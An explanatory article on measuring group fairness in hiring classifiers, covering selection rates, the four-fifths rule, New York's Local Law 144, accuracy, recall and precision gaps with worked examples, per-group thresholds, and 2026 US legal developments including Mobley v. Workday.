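# Fairness metrics in hiring classifiers: accuracy, precision, recall and AUC gaps between groups, and why validation and test results can disagree

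## How a hiring classifier works and how its errors are counted by group

A hiring classifier is a computer program that scores a job applicant from information about them and uses the score to determine whether to recommend them. Developers usually build one with machine learning. They start with the records of past applicants or employees, each with a known outcome such as "was hired", and use a computer to fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the rest of the record. Employers buy these programs mostly because one vacancy can draw more applications than their staff can read.

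Every classifier makes mistakes, and they may affect some groups of applicants, such as women, older people or members of an ethnic minority, more than others. A fairness metric measures this disparity. The auditor computes an ordinary performance measure, such as the share of good candidates the classifier finds, separately for each group, then subtracts one result from the other to get the gap. Different measures can produce gaps that favor different groups. A gap can also be small on the data a developer used to choose a model but much larger on new data.

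### Where classifiers sit in hiring

*Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, a survey by Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025), divides hiring into four stages. In *sourcing*, the employer gathers a pool of candidates, using programs to place job adverts, search CV databases and rank people for openings. *Screening* cuts the pool to a manageable size using questionnaires, chatbots, games that measure soft skills, and recorded video interviews that a program scores. In *selection*, people interview the remaining candidates, and software helps with background checks and salary offers. *Evaluation* comes after hiring and covers performance ratings, promotion and dismissal. Records from this stage, such as how long people stayed and how their managers rated them, can become the outcomes used to train the next screening program.

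The stages of hiring overlap, so a program that scores CVs against a job description may do sourcing for one employer and screening for another. Research on fair hiring has looked almost entirely at the early stages. Of the 20 datasets that Fabris and colleagues found in this research, 11 concern sourcing, 8 concern screening, 1 concerns evaluation and none concern selection.

Employers also seem to use their tools early in hiring. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for its report *Recruitment rewired*. According to the report's *Key findings* chapter, employers mostly used automation before any direct human contact, either for jobs with very many applicants or for graduate and early-career jobs where applicants have little to put on a CV. The tools scored written applications,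 performance in games and psychometric tests, and interview transcripts. One company in the report had about 10,000 applications for 100 places.

Not every automatic filter is a classifier. Many of these employers began with what the trade calls "kill questions", such as whether the applicant may legally work in the UK. These questions apply a fixed rule rather than a prediction learned from data.

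It is hard to say how common classifiers are, because survey results differ widely. SHRM, the American association of HR professionals, found in *The State of AI in HR 2026* that 39% of its respondents had AI in their HR department and 27% had it in recruiting. The report gives its sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% had AI in HR. Resume Genius, a company that sells résumé-writing tools, surveyed 1,500 US hiring managers and hiring team members, and reports that 87% of hiring managers use AI in at least one part of recruitment, most often to screen résumés (58%).

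The figures may differ partly because the questions did. A manager who pastes CVs into a chatbot uses AI even if the organisation hasn't adopted any. "AI in recruiting" also covers more than classification, since the common uses SHRM lists include writing job adverts and scheduling interviews as well as screening and matching résumés. So neither figure measures the share of applicants who face a classifier. SHRM's figure is probably the safer guide to formal adoption by organisations, and its breakdown by employer size matters most here because large employers receive a great many of the applications.

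### What goes in, and what the classifier learns to predict

The inputs, which developers call features, can be almost anything a computer can turn into numbers, such as years of experience, words in a CV, answers to a questionnaire or reaction times in a game. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the records of pymetrics, a vendor of game-based screening, for about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022, so they describe an older generation of tools, but few outsiders have seen how a deployed system works in this much detail.

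Applicants to these positions played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a separate classifier, using the gameplay of at least 50 people who already held the job as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative examples. The classifier therefore learned to distinguish people who play like the current staff from people who play like everybody else. The employer influenced it mainly by choosing which employees supplied the positive examples.

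A classifier's predictions are scored against an outcome called the *label*. For pymetrics, a positive label meant roughly that the person already worked for the employer in that role. In the datasets that Fabris and colleagues collected, the label is variously whether the applicant got a callback, whether they got an offer, how long they stayed, how a manager rated them, or how employable a crowdworker thought they looked in a YouTube clip. The same person could easily have a positive label based on callbacks and a negative one based on a manager's rating. By convention, an applicant with a positive label is called *qualified*, though this is not always the same as being able to do the job. A group's *base rate* is the share of its applicants who are qualified in this sense.

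*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) describes recruiters using large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to evaluate candidates, match them to jobs and rank them, sometimes one at a time and sometimes at scale. A general-purpose model may produce a score without ever having trained on the employer's labels. An auditor can still count its errors in the same way, because the count requires knowing only whom the system recommended, who was qualified and who belongs to which group, not how the model works.

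### From a score to a recommendation

Most classifiers give each applicant a score, often between 0 and 1, and recommend those who score above a *threshold*. The pymetrics threshold was 0.5, and on average 58.2% of the applicants for a position scored above it. The average position had 2,404 applications, so about a thousand applicants fell below the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues treat these applicants as rejected, since a hiring manager with that many applications is unlikely to open the lowest-scoring ones.

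Some employers ask for a ranking instead of setting a fixed threshold. If the recruiter calls the top 50, the fiftieth applicant's score serves as the threshold, and it rises or falls with the strength of the pool. So researchers often evaluate rankings with the same measures as classifiers, as Fabris and colleagues observe.

The threshold is harder to locate when candidates are sorted into bands. Some pymetrics clients saw three or five tiers instead of a yes or no. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* chapter, a manager sees each candidate marked red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice starts with the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. For a red candidate, the threshold is clearly the border with amber, but for an amber candidate it depends on how much time the manager has.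 An auditor has to pick one of the two borders, and the gaps between groups may well differ depending on the choice.

In the same case study, the ICO concluded that many employers were probably relying on decisions that no human had meaningfully made, especially when rejecting applicants, even though most of those it spoke to believed their tools only supported human decisions. Reviewers read high-scoring applications carefully but reject low-scoring ones with a click. Errors below the threshold therefore deserve at least as much attention as errors above it, because a person may still catch an unsuitable applicant whom the classifier recommended but is much less likely to take a second look at a suitable one it passed over.

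### Training, validation and test sets

Developers usually split their labelled records into three parts rather than using all of them to build the classifier.

The *training set* is the part of the data the computer uses to fit its formula. Performance on this part is a poor guide to performance on new data, because a flexible enough formula can memorise the answers.

The *validation set* is data that the developer holds back from training and uses to make choices. Suppose the developer has trained twelve versions of a classifier, with different features or settings. Running them all on the validation set shows which does best on applicants who weren't in the training data. The developer can also use the validation set to set the threshold and compare groups. If the most accurate version has a large gap between men and women and the second most accurate has a small one, the developer might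 pick the second.

The developer should use the *test set* only once, after making all the choices, to estimate how the finished classifier will perform. It has to be separate from the validation set because the developer chose the final version for its good validation results, which may be partly due to luck. This rule of single use is easy to break. A developer who dislikes the gap between groups in the test results, adjusts the threshold and runs the test again is using the test set as a second validation set.

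*Group Fairness Metrics*, an online tutorial, uses an invented table of job applicants that lists their experience, test score, interview score, average grade, gender, and whether they were hired. It trains one simple model on half the rows and computes every group comparison on the other half. It has no validation set because, with one model and a standard threshold, there is nothing to choose. Commercial developers usually have several models or thresholds to choose from. Vendors also keep test data for audits. For example, Fabris and colleagues list a pymetrics test set, with self-reported gender and race, that the company used to check its models before deploying them.

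### Counting right and wrong recommendations

When the classifier runs on applicants whose labels are known, each applicant falls into one of four cells in a grid called a confusion table.

| | Qualified | Not qualified |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommended** | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| **Not recommended** | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

A true positive is a qualified applicant whom the classifier recommends, and a true negative is an unqualified one whom it passes over. The errors are false positives, who are unqualified applicants it recommends, and false negatives, who are qualified applicants it passes over. A false positive leads to a wasted interview or a bad hire. When a false negative occurs, a qualified applicant misses out on the job, and the employer usually never finds out.

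To compare groups, the auditor fills in one such table for each group. All the measures below except the AUC are calculated from these four counts, and they differ in which people the denominator includes.

| Metric | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | Share of all applicants whom the classifier recommends |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | Share of all applicants whom it places correctly |
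| Recall, or true positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of qualified applicants whom it recommends |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of unqualified applicants whom it recommends |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of recommended applicants who are qualified |

Recall and precision are easy to mix up because both have true positives in the numerator. Recall is the share of qualified applicants whom the classifier selects, while precision is the share of selected applicants who are qualified. Some papers replace recall with the false negative rate, the share of qualified applicants whom the classifier misses, which equals 100% minus recall.

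The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly drawn qualified applicant scores higher than a randomly drawn unqualified one. It depends on the scores and not on any threshold, so it can't be calculated from the four counts of true and false positives and negatives.

Several of these comparisons have names in the research literature. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for a free software library that many auditors use, lists the standard ones. *Demographic parity* means that the groups have equal selection rates. *Equal opportunity* means that they have equal recall. *Equalized odds* is stricter and requires both equal recall and equal false positive rates.

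The choice among them is partly a choice of whose side to look from. Fabris and colleagues call selection rate and recall measures of *outcome fairness*, because they track something the candidate wants, namely to get through. Measures of *accuracy fairness* look from the employer's side and ask whether the predictions are equally good for each group, without regard to which kind of error a candidate would mind. Of the 21 main measures that they found in hiring research, 13 are of the outcome kind and 3 of the accuracy kind. A precision gap is not on the list, and neither is a gap in AUC. (One entry does use the AUC, but for another purpose: to measure how easily a program can guess an applicant's gender or race from the other features.)

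The measures also differ in what data they need. Selection rate needs only the recommendations and each applicant's group. The others also need labels, which may take months or years to arrive, or never arrive. Group membership is often missing too. In the pymetrics data, only 40.2% of applicants reported their race, and gender is missing for 52%, so any comparison between groups there includes only people who chose to answer, at employers that allowed the question.

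### Model 1: a worked example

Consider an invented classifier, Model 1, and 1,500 applicants whom its developer held back from training. Group A has 1,000 applicants, of whom 400 are qualified. Group B has 500, of whom 100 are qualified. The base rates are therefore 40% and 20%. Model 1 produces these counts:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 320 | 60 |
| False negatives | 80 | 40 |
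| False positives | 120 | 40 |
| True negatives | 480 | 360 |
| **All applicants** | **1,000** | **500** |

In group A, Model 1 recommends 320 + 120 = 440 of 1,000 people, a selection rate of 44%. It classifies 320 + 480 = 800 of them correctly, an accuracy of 80%. It identifies 320 of the 400 qualified applicants, a recall of 80%, and wrongly recommends 120 of the 600 unqualified ones, a false positive rate of 20%. Of the 440 people it recommends, 320 are qualified, a precision of about 73%. The same calculations give the group B column.

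| Metric | Group A | Group B | Gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 44% | 20% | 24 points |
| Accuracy | 80% | 84% | −4 points |
| Recall | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| False positive rate | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Precision | 73% | 60% | 13 points |

Model 1 serves group B worse by selection rate, recall and precision. It selects group B applicants at 0.45 times the rate of group A applicants, well below the four-fifths ratio that US regulators use as a warning sign. Its recall is lower for group B because it rejects 40% of qualified applicants in that group, compared with 20% in group A. Its precision is also lower for group B, so a larger share of the applicants it recommends from that group are unqualified.

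Accuracy, though, is higher for group B, so a vendor could truthfully tell a client that the classifier makes fewer mistakes per applicant in group B than in group A.

An unqualified applicant in group A is twice as likely to be recommended by Model 1 as an unqualified applicant in group B. The employer benefits from the lower false positive rate in group B, but unqualified applicants in that group have less chance of being recommended by mistake. Whether that counts as a disadvantage depends on how well one thinks the label measures qualification.

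It would be natural to suspect that the numbers were picked to produce this muddle, and they were. But the tutorial's invented hiring data, which its author made up to illustrate the formulas, show something similar. Working back from the published rates gives the counts for each gender in the test half:

| | Men | Women | Non-binary applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 654 | 444 | 102 |
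| Qualified (label "hired") | 148 | 69 | 14 |
| Selection rate | 23% | 15% | 11% |
| Accuracy | 91% | 93% | 93% |
| Recall | 81% | 74% | 64% |
| False positive rate | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| Precision | 81% | 77% | 82% |

Before rounding, accuracy is highest for non-binary applicants, who have the lowest recall, and lowest for men, who have the highest recall. Precision is also highest for non-binary applicants, slightly lower for men, and lowest for women. In Model 1, by contrast, the group with the lower recall also had the lower precision. The non-binary figures are based on very few people. The 64% recall means the classifier found 9 qualified applicants and missed 5, so two or three different recommendations would have changed it considerably.

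## Selection rates and overall accuracy

The selection rate is the easiest of these measures to compare because it needs no labels. An employer can calculate it across all applicants as soon as the classifier has run. It is also the starting point for US law on hiring tests and for most audits that try to follow that law.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Auditors usually compare two groups' selection rates using the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. For Model 1 it is 0.20 / 0.44 = 0.45.

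US regulators have compared this ratio with four-fifths since 1978, when the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, and three other federal agencies issued the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. If the selection rate for "any race, sex, or ethnic group" is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally take that as evidence of *adverse impact*. Model 1 would have to recommend at least 176 people from group B, rather than 100, to meet this threshold.

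An employer has to show that a test is valid, meaning roughly that it measures something the job requires, only if the test has an adverse impact. Validation is technical and expensive, so employers have a strong reason to keep the ratio of selection rates above four-fifths, as Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*.

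The Guidelines call the four-fifths rule a rule of thumb, and it has never been a rule of law. Under the Guidelines, a smaller difference may count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. In court, a claim of *disparate impact* (that a practice neutral on its face falls more harshly on one group) has three steps. First, the applicants show that a particular practice causes a disparity. Courts mostly use tests of statistical significance at this step, and a ratio below four-fifths is neither necessary nor sufficient. The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by pointing to an equally effective alternative with less impact, though Raghavan and Kim note that very few cases succeed this way.

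### New York City's Local Law 144

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021. Since 2023, employers who use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city have needed an independent bias audit. The auditor computes impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The law sets no pass mark (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023, *Local Law 144*). An auditor would report an impact ratio of 0.45 for Model 1, and this law would still allow the employer to use it.

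Many tools give a score and leave the threshold to the employer, so there is no selection rate to report. The city first proposed comparing the groups' average scores, but its revised rules use the median score of the whole sample. The auditor treats everyone above the median as selected and computes the impact ratio as usual.

Filippi and colleagues, who work for the company Holistic AI, show how this can go wrong. In one of their examples two groups both average 50 points, but one group's scores bunch around 50 and the other's spread out. Suppose the scores follow bell curves with standard deviations of 6 and 14, which is one case of their example. The selection rates then depend on the threshold like this:

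| Threshold | Bunched group selected | Spread-out group selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95% | 76% | 0.80 |
| 50 (the median) | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 60 | 5% | 24% | 0.20 |

The audit would report a perfect 1.00, but an employer who interviews only people scoring above 60 would select the bunched group at a fifth of the other group's rate. An employer with a threshold of 40 would select the bunched group at the higher rate.

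This matters more the further the employer's real threshold is from the median. The pymetrics classifiers recommended 58% of applicants on average, so the median would have been a tolerable substitute for the real threshold. The median would be nearly useless for predicting who gets the job at the company in the ICO's report, which had 10,000 applications for 100 places.

Filippi and colleagues propose computing the ratio at every possible selection rate, from selecting everyone to selecting nobody. The auditor would then report either the average ratio or the share of selection rates at which the ratio is at least 0.8. Both measures treat every selection rate as equally likely, which is reasonable only when the auditor doesn't know where the threshold will be. An auditor who knows the threshold should compute the ratio there.

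### Comparing applicants for the same kind of job

A low impact ratio can also come from adding different jobs together. Suppose that Model 1 screened for two vacancies, with these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| First job | 416 of 800 recommended (52%) | 52 of 100 recommended (52%) |
| Second job | 24 of 200 recommended (12%) | 48 of 400 recommended (12%) |
| **Both jobs** | **440 of 1,000 (44%)** | **100 of 500 (20%)** |

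The impact ratio is 1.00 within each job but 0.45 overall, because most of group B applied for the job with the low selection rate. *Conditional demographic parity* means that groups have equal selection rates among applicants who share a relevant characteristic, such as the job they applied for or their qualification.

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, used this measure at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI system has first offered them a list of 100 candidates, which they can use or skip. Over 27 months and 58,765 vacancies, women's selection rate was 0.70 times men's among the AI's top picks. The ratio was 0.81 among the people recruiters contacted without using the list, and 0.85 when recruiters looked at the list and then searched further. Recruiters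 decided when to use the list, often according to the type of job, so the AI may not have caused the difference between 0.81 and 0.85.

Those three ratios compare women and men across all the CVs online at the time, so they are ordinary impact ratios. The gap also appears within job categories, so it isn't just the result of Jobindex having more vacancies in fields where men look for work. When Kaya and Bogers compared the contacted candidates with the available CVs in each category, women were over-represented in only 13 of 87. Even in childcare, where women had 63.7% of the CVs, recruiters contacted men at a higher rate.

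Deciding what to condition on is hard. In the invented example, equal rates within each job are a much weaker defense of the employer if it showed its adverts for the first job mainly to group A, because the sorting into jobs then also needs explaining. Conditioning on a school, a previous employer or an unbroken work history raises the same problem. Each extra condition also leaves fewer people to compare.

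### What the impact ratio leaves out

The impact ratio does not account for who was qualified. The four hypothetical classifiers below, including Model 1, all screen the same 1,500 applicants. In this pool, 40% of group A and 20% of group B are qualified.

| Classifier | Selected, A | Selected, B | Impact ratio | Recall, A | Recall, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 44% | 20% | 0.45 | 80% | 60% |
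| Never makes a mistake | 40% | 20% | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| Lottery for everyone | 30% | 30% | 1.00 | 30% | 30% |
| No mistakes in A, lottery in B | 40% | 40% | 1.00 | 100% | 40% |

The perfect classifier fails the four-fifths test by almost as much as Model 1, because a perfect classifier's impact ratio equals the ratio of the base rates. A low ratio therefore doesn't by itself show that the employer turned away qualified people. The employer may still have treated group B unfairly, since the labels themselves may be unfair.

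The lottery passes the selection-rate test, barring chance differences in the draw, although it predicts nothing. Raghavan and Kim make the same point about every test that compares selection rates. The last classifier is worse because it selects all the qualified applicants in group A but picks from group B at random. It rejects 60 of the 100 qualified applicants in group B, and most of the 200 it recommends from that group are unqualified. If the employer interviews everyone recommended, group B will do badly, and the employer may blame the group rather than the classifier.

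Labels for everyone would expose the problem, but an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have done in the job. (Matched-pair tests, in which an auditor submits near-identical applications that differ in the applicant's apparent group, are another way to look for bias without labels.)

### Objections to the four-fifths rule, and reasons to keep it

Raghavan and Kim also object that the four-fifths rule is unreliable when numbers are small. A firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women has a ratio of 0.67 and fails, as does a firm that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. But if the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed for discriminating against men. The evidence against the large firm is stronger but not overwhelming, because even if it treated men and women exactly alike, chance would produce a difference that big about one time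 in ten. Model 1's difference of 24 points among 1,500 applicants is far too large to be due to chance.

The four-fifths rule is also harder for selective employers to pass. An employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.75 and fails, while one that hires 90% and 73% has a ratio of 0.81 and passes. Yet if each employer hired Black applicants at the same rate as white applicants, the first would hire 5 more per thousand Black applicants and the second would hire 170 more. The second employer would look much worse if auditors compared rejection rates instead, because it rejects Black applicants 2.7 times as often as white applicants.

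A developer can make the selection rates match by choosing a suitable threshold, even when one group ranks well below the other. If a recruiter works down the ranking from the top, the matching rates do little for the lower-ranked group. A developer can also test the tool on a sample in which candidates from the group it tends to reject are unusually strong. Even an honest result applies only to a particular set of applicants, so a tool that passes in New York may fail in Atlanta. When a tool searches a database for the ten best matches, it isn't obvious who counts as an applicant. Kaya and Bogers counted every CV online, but a vendor might prefer to count only people in the right industry.

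Raghavan and Kim would nonetheless keep comparisons of selection rates, mainly because these don't depend on labels, which may be biased. Suppose an employer used to discriminate against women and trains a classifier on its own past hiring decisions. The labels will mark women it unfairly rejected as unsuitable. A classifier that reproduces those decisions will have high recall and accuracy for both sexes, but its selection rates will still differ. Selection rates can also be measured for the actual applicants once the tool is in use, when most labels are unavailable.

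A low ratio also gives developers a reason to look for another model. Research has found that several models can be about equally accurate overall but differ a lot in whom they select. A developer who only maximises accuracy has no reason to prefer the one with the smallest disparity.

They propose keeping the ratio in audits and adding measurements that developers can make before deployment, while they still have labels. These include error rates such as precision and recall, both overall and for each group, and a check on whether equal scores lead to equal outcomes across groups. They also propose that passing an audit should not protect the employer from later lawsuits. This approach seems about right for a first screen. Model 1's ratio of 0.45 is a good reason to investigate, but an auditor can learn very little from a ratio near 1.00 without the error rates.

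### Federal law and *Mobley v. Workday* in 2026

The US government is now withdrawing its support for the rule. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel published *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, an opinion written for the chair of the EEOC. (Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans job discrimination.) The opinion concludes that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because an employer can be liable for unequal results whatever its likely intent, which pushes employers to take race into account to protect themselves. One of its examples is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam on which white candidates did better, because it feared a lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself discrimination.

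The opinion would make disparate-impact claims, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991, much harder to win, though it doesn't abolish them. The Office of Legal Counsel presumes that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are job-related, and would hold employers liable only for irrational or arbitrary practices. Applicants would also need specific evidence of an equally effective alternative. On this reading, how low the ratio is would matter less than whether the classifier has any plausible connection to the job.

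Opponents dispute the premise. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) argues that the threat of liability has led employers to examine their selection criteria more rigorously, and that the administration is encouraging them to ignore the harm their policies do. The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind judges, so rejected applicants can still sue on their own and courts can follow the older precedents.

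The Guidelines were still in force when the opinion came out. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected that a final rule rescinding their interpretive parts would be issued in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027. Other agencies could keep applying their own versions. By October the rescission had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. J. J. Keller's *The EEOC's 2026 regulatory agenda includes changes to the PWFA* (2026) lists a separate proposal on the agenda to rescind the Guidelines' record-keeping provisions. Losing those provisions could matter more to auditors than losing the four-fifths rule, because nobody can compute a group's selection rate if the employer didn't count that group's applicants.

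A private lawsuit has become the main test of how discrimination law applies to hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says employers using its platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. On June 22, 2026, federal judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss most of the disputed claims, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. Lin held that California's discrimination law can cover Workday's conduct in the state even when the applicant and the job are elsewhere. Lin also allowed a claim that the software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. The claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and people over 40 remain, but one on behalf of Asian American applicants failed on procedural grounds.

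The ruling allows the claims to proceed but doesn't decide whether Workday's tools discriminate. Workday denies that they do, and says its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". That answers a charge of deliberate discrimination but not one of disparate impact, which concerns practices that ignore group membership and still disadvantage a group. To argue disparate impact, the two sides will need selection rates. There should be plenty of data, since Workday's tools rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, according to court filings cited by Sellers. Two of the surviving claims concern age and disability, which neither the four-fifths rule nor the required categories of Local Law 144 cover, so a vendor could pass an audit under both without knowing how its tool treats older applicants.

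### Why accuracy is higher for the group with lower recall

Accuracy does take account of who was qualified, but comparing it between groups can hide a difference in the share of qualified applicants the model misses. Model 1 is more accurate for group B than for group A, yet it misses twice as large a share of group B's qualified applicants.

A short derivation explains how that can happen. Take a group of *N* applicants. The number who are qualified is the base rate times *N*, and the classifier recommends a share of them equal to its recall:

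TP = base rate × recall × *N*

The remaining (1 − base rate) × *N* applicants are unqualified. The classifier wrongly recommends a share of them equal to the false positive rate and correctly passes over the rest:

TN = (1 − base rate) × (1 − false positive rate) × *N*

Accuracy is (TP + TN) / *N*, so *N* cancels out:

**accuracy = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false positive rate)**

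In other words, accuracy is a weighted average of how well the classifier treats qualified people and how well it screens out unqualified ones, and the base rate sets the weights. For Model 1:

- Group A: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.32 + 0.48 = 0.80
- Group B: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.12 + 0.72 = 0.84

Model 1's recall is weak in group B, but recall has a weight of only 0.2 in that group's accuracy. The other 0.8 is the weight on correctly rejecting unqualified applicants, which Model 1 does very well in group B, partly because it recommends so few people from that group. If group B had group A's base rate and Model 1 kept the same recall and false positive rate, its accuracy there would be 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 78%, and the accuracy gap would reverse, even though the classifier would treat qualified and unqualified people in group B exactly as before.

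Now suppose the employer rejects everyone in group B. The group's recall and false positive rate are both 0%, so its accuracy is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 80%, the same as group A's under Model 1. The accuracy gap falls from 4 points to zero, so a developer who aimed to equalise accuracy could succeed this way. The developer might not notice the problem from overall accuracy, which would fall only from 81.3% to 80% across all 1,500 applicants.

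Rejecting everyone gives an accuracy of 1 minus the base rate, which is a useful baseline. Model 1 beats it by 20 points in group A, where the baseline is 60%, but by only 4 points in group B. In the invented hiring data from the *Group Fairness Metrics* tutorial, accuracy was lowest for men, but the improvement over rejecting everyone was about 14 points for men, 8 for women and 7 for non-binary applicants. *Balanced accuracy* also adjusts for the base rate, by giving the two parts of the formula equal weight. By that measure, Model 1 scores 80% in group A and 75% in group B.

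### When equal accuracy is a reasonable demand

Accuracy counts rejecting a qualified applicant and recommending an unqualified one equally. Equal accuracy therefore means equal treatment only if the two mistakes are about equally harmful. Suppose two groups both have a base rate of 50%. In the first, the classifier misses 40% of qualified applicants and never recommends an unqualified one. In the second, it finds every qualified applicant but also recommends 40% of the unqualified ones. Accuracy is 80% in both groups, although the mistakes deny qualified applicants a chance at the job in the first group and give unqualified applicants one in the second.

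Weighting the mistakes, for example by counting a missed qualified applicant as five times as bad as a wasted interview, doesn't fix this for Model 1. Per 100 applicants, the model misses 8 qualified people in each group and wrongly recommends 12 unqualified people in group A and 8 in group B, so group B's weighted total is no higher than group A's whatever the weights. Group B's disadvantage appears only when the misses are divided by the number of qualified applicants, which is 40 per 100 in group A and 20 per 100 in group B. The model misses 20% of qualified applicants in group A and 40% in group B. The base rates therefore also need to be similar.

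Both conditions can hold when an employer that has already hired a class of graduates uses a classifier to divide them between two equally attractive training programmes. Wrongly assigning someone to either programme does about the same harm. If each programme also suits similar shares of men and women, a gap in accuracy would mean that the tool works less well for one sex.

Screening job applicants is rarely like that. The employer pays for interviewing an unsuitable person and can correct the mistake at the interview. A wrongful rejection mostly harms the applicant, and the ICO found that reviewers tend to reject low scorers with a click. Base rates also often differ between groups, because the applicants differ or because the labels reflect past prejudice, and they are usually low when there are many applicants per place. If the label is "was hired", the company with 10,000 applications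 for 100 places has a base rate of about 1%. A program that rejected every applicant would then be 99% accurate, with hardly any accuracy gap between groups.

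## Recall gaps and the qualified applicants who are turned away

Unlike accuracy, recall is calculated only over qualified applicants, so it doesn't change merely because few of a group's members are qualified. Model 1 missed 80 of 400 qualified applicants in group A (20%) and 40 of 100 in group B (40%), so group B had the higher miss rate even though fewer of its applicants were missed. To close the 20-point gap without changing group A's results, Model 1 would have to identify 20 of the 40 qualified applicants it missed in group B.

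### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

The two standard requirements for recall come from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A classifier satisfies *equalized odds* if, among applicants with the same label, the chance of a recommendation doesn't depend on the group. With two groups and a yes-or-no label, that gives two equations:

P(recommended | qualified, group A) = P(recommended | qualified, group B)

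P(recommended | unqualified, group A) = P(recommended | unqualified, group B)

The first equation requires equal recall and the second requires equal false positive rates. *Equal opportunity* keeps only the first. Model 1 fails both.

Hardt and colleagues wanted to replace the requirement of equal selection rates, which even a perfect classifier fails whenever base rates differ between groups. A perfect classifier always meets both of their conditions, because its recall is 100% and its false positive rate is 0% in every group.

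Equal opportunity, a weaker condition than equalized odds, is meant for cases where the positive label is associated with something people want, such as a loan or a promotion. It requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) recommends equal opportunity where false negatives are a bigger worry than false positives. This is usually true of job screening, because a wrongful rejection mostly harms the applicant.

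### Closing the gap with separate thresholds

Hardt and colleagues also show how to adjust an existing classifier without retraining it. The developer keeps the scores but sets a different threshold for each group. Suppose Model 1's threshold is 0.5 and group B's scores look like this:

| Score | Qualified | Unqualified |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 20 | 60 |
| Below 0.4 | 20 | 300 |

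If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.4 for group B alone, Model 1 recommends 80 of the group's 100 qualified applicants, and recall is 80% in both groups. Model 1 also recommends 60 more unqualified applicants from group B, so the group's false positive rate rises from 10% to 25% and precision falls from 60% to 44%. The employer has to interview 80 more people to find 20 more who are qualified. Group B's selection rate rises from 20% to 36%, which raises the impact ratio from 0.45 to 0.82, just above four-fifths.

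The developer could also satisfy equal opportunity by raising group A's threshold until the group's recall fell to 60%. That would reject 80 more qualified people in group A and help nobody in group B. This would still meet the definition because it sets no minimum for recall.

Equalized odds is harder to reach. With the lower threshold, the false positive rate is 25% in group B and 20% in group A. If Model 1 is worse at telling qualified from unqualified people in group B at every threshold, no pair of fixed thresholds will equalise both recall and the false positive rate, so the method needs some randomness. One way is to select one in twelve group A applicants at random, ignore their scores, and recommend a random four-fifths of them. Recall in group A stays at 80% and its false positive rate rises to 25%. This achieves equalized odds, but only because Model 1 recommends about 30 more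 unqualified people from group A. A few qualified people in group A also miss out on a recommendation because of the random selection.

Hardt and colleagues estimated how much such rules cost a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. The label was whether the person later defaulted on any account, and the groups were Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people. They assumed the lender profits only from people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. With one threshold for everyone, Black people who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify for a loan than their white or Asian counterparts. The table shows the lender's profit under each rule, as a share of what it could earn by setting the most profitable threshold for each group.

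| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Equal selection rates | 69.8% |

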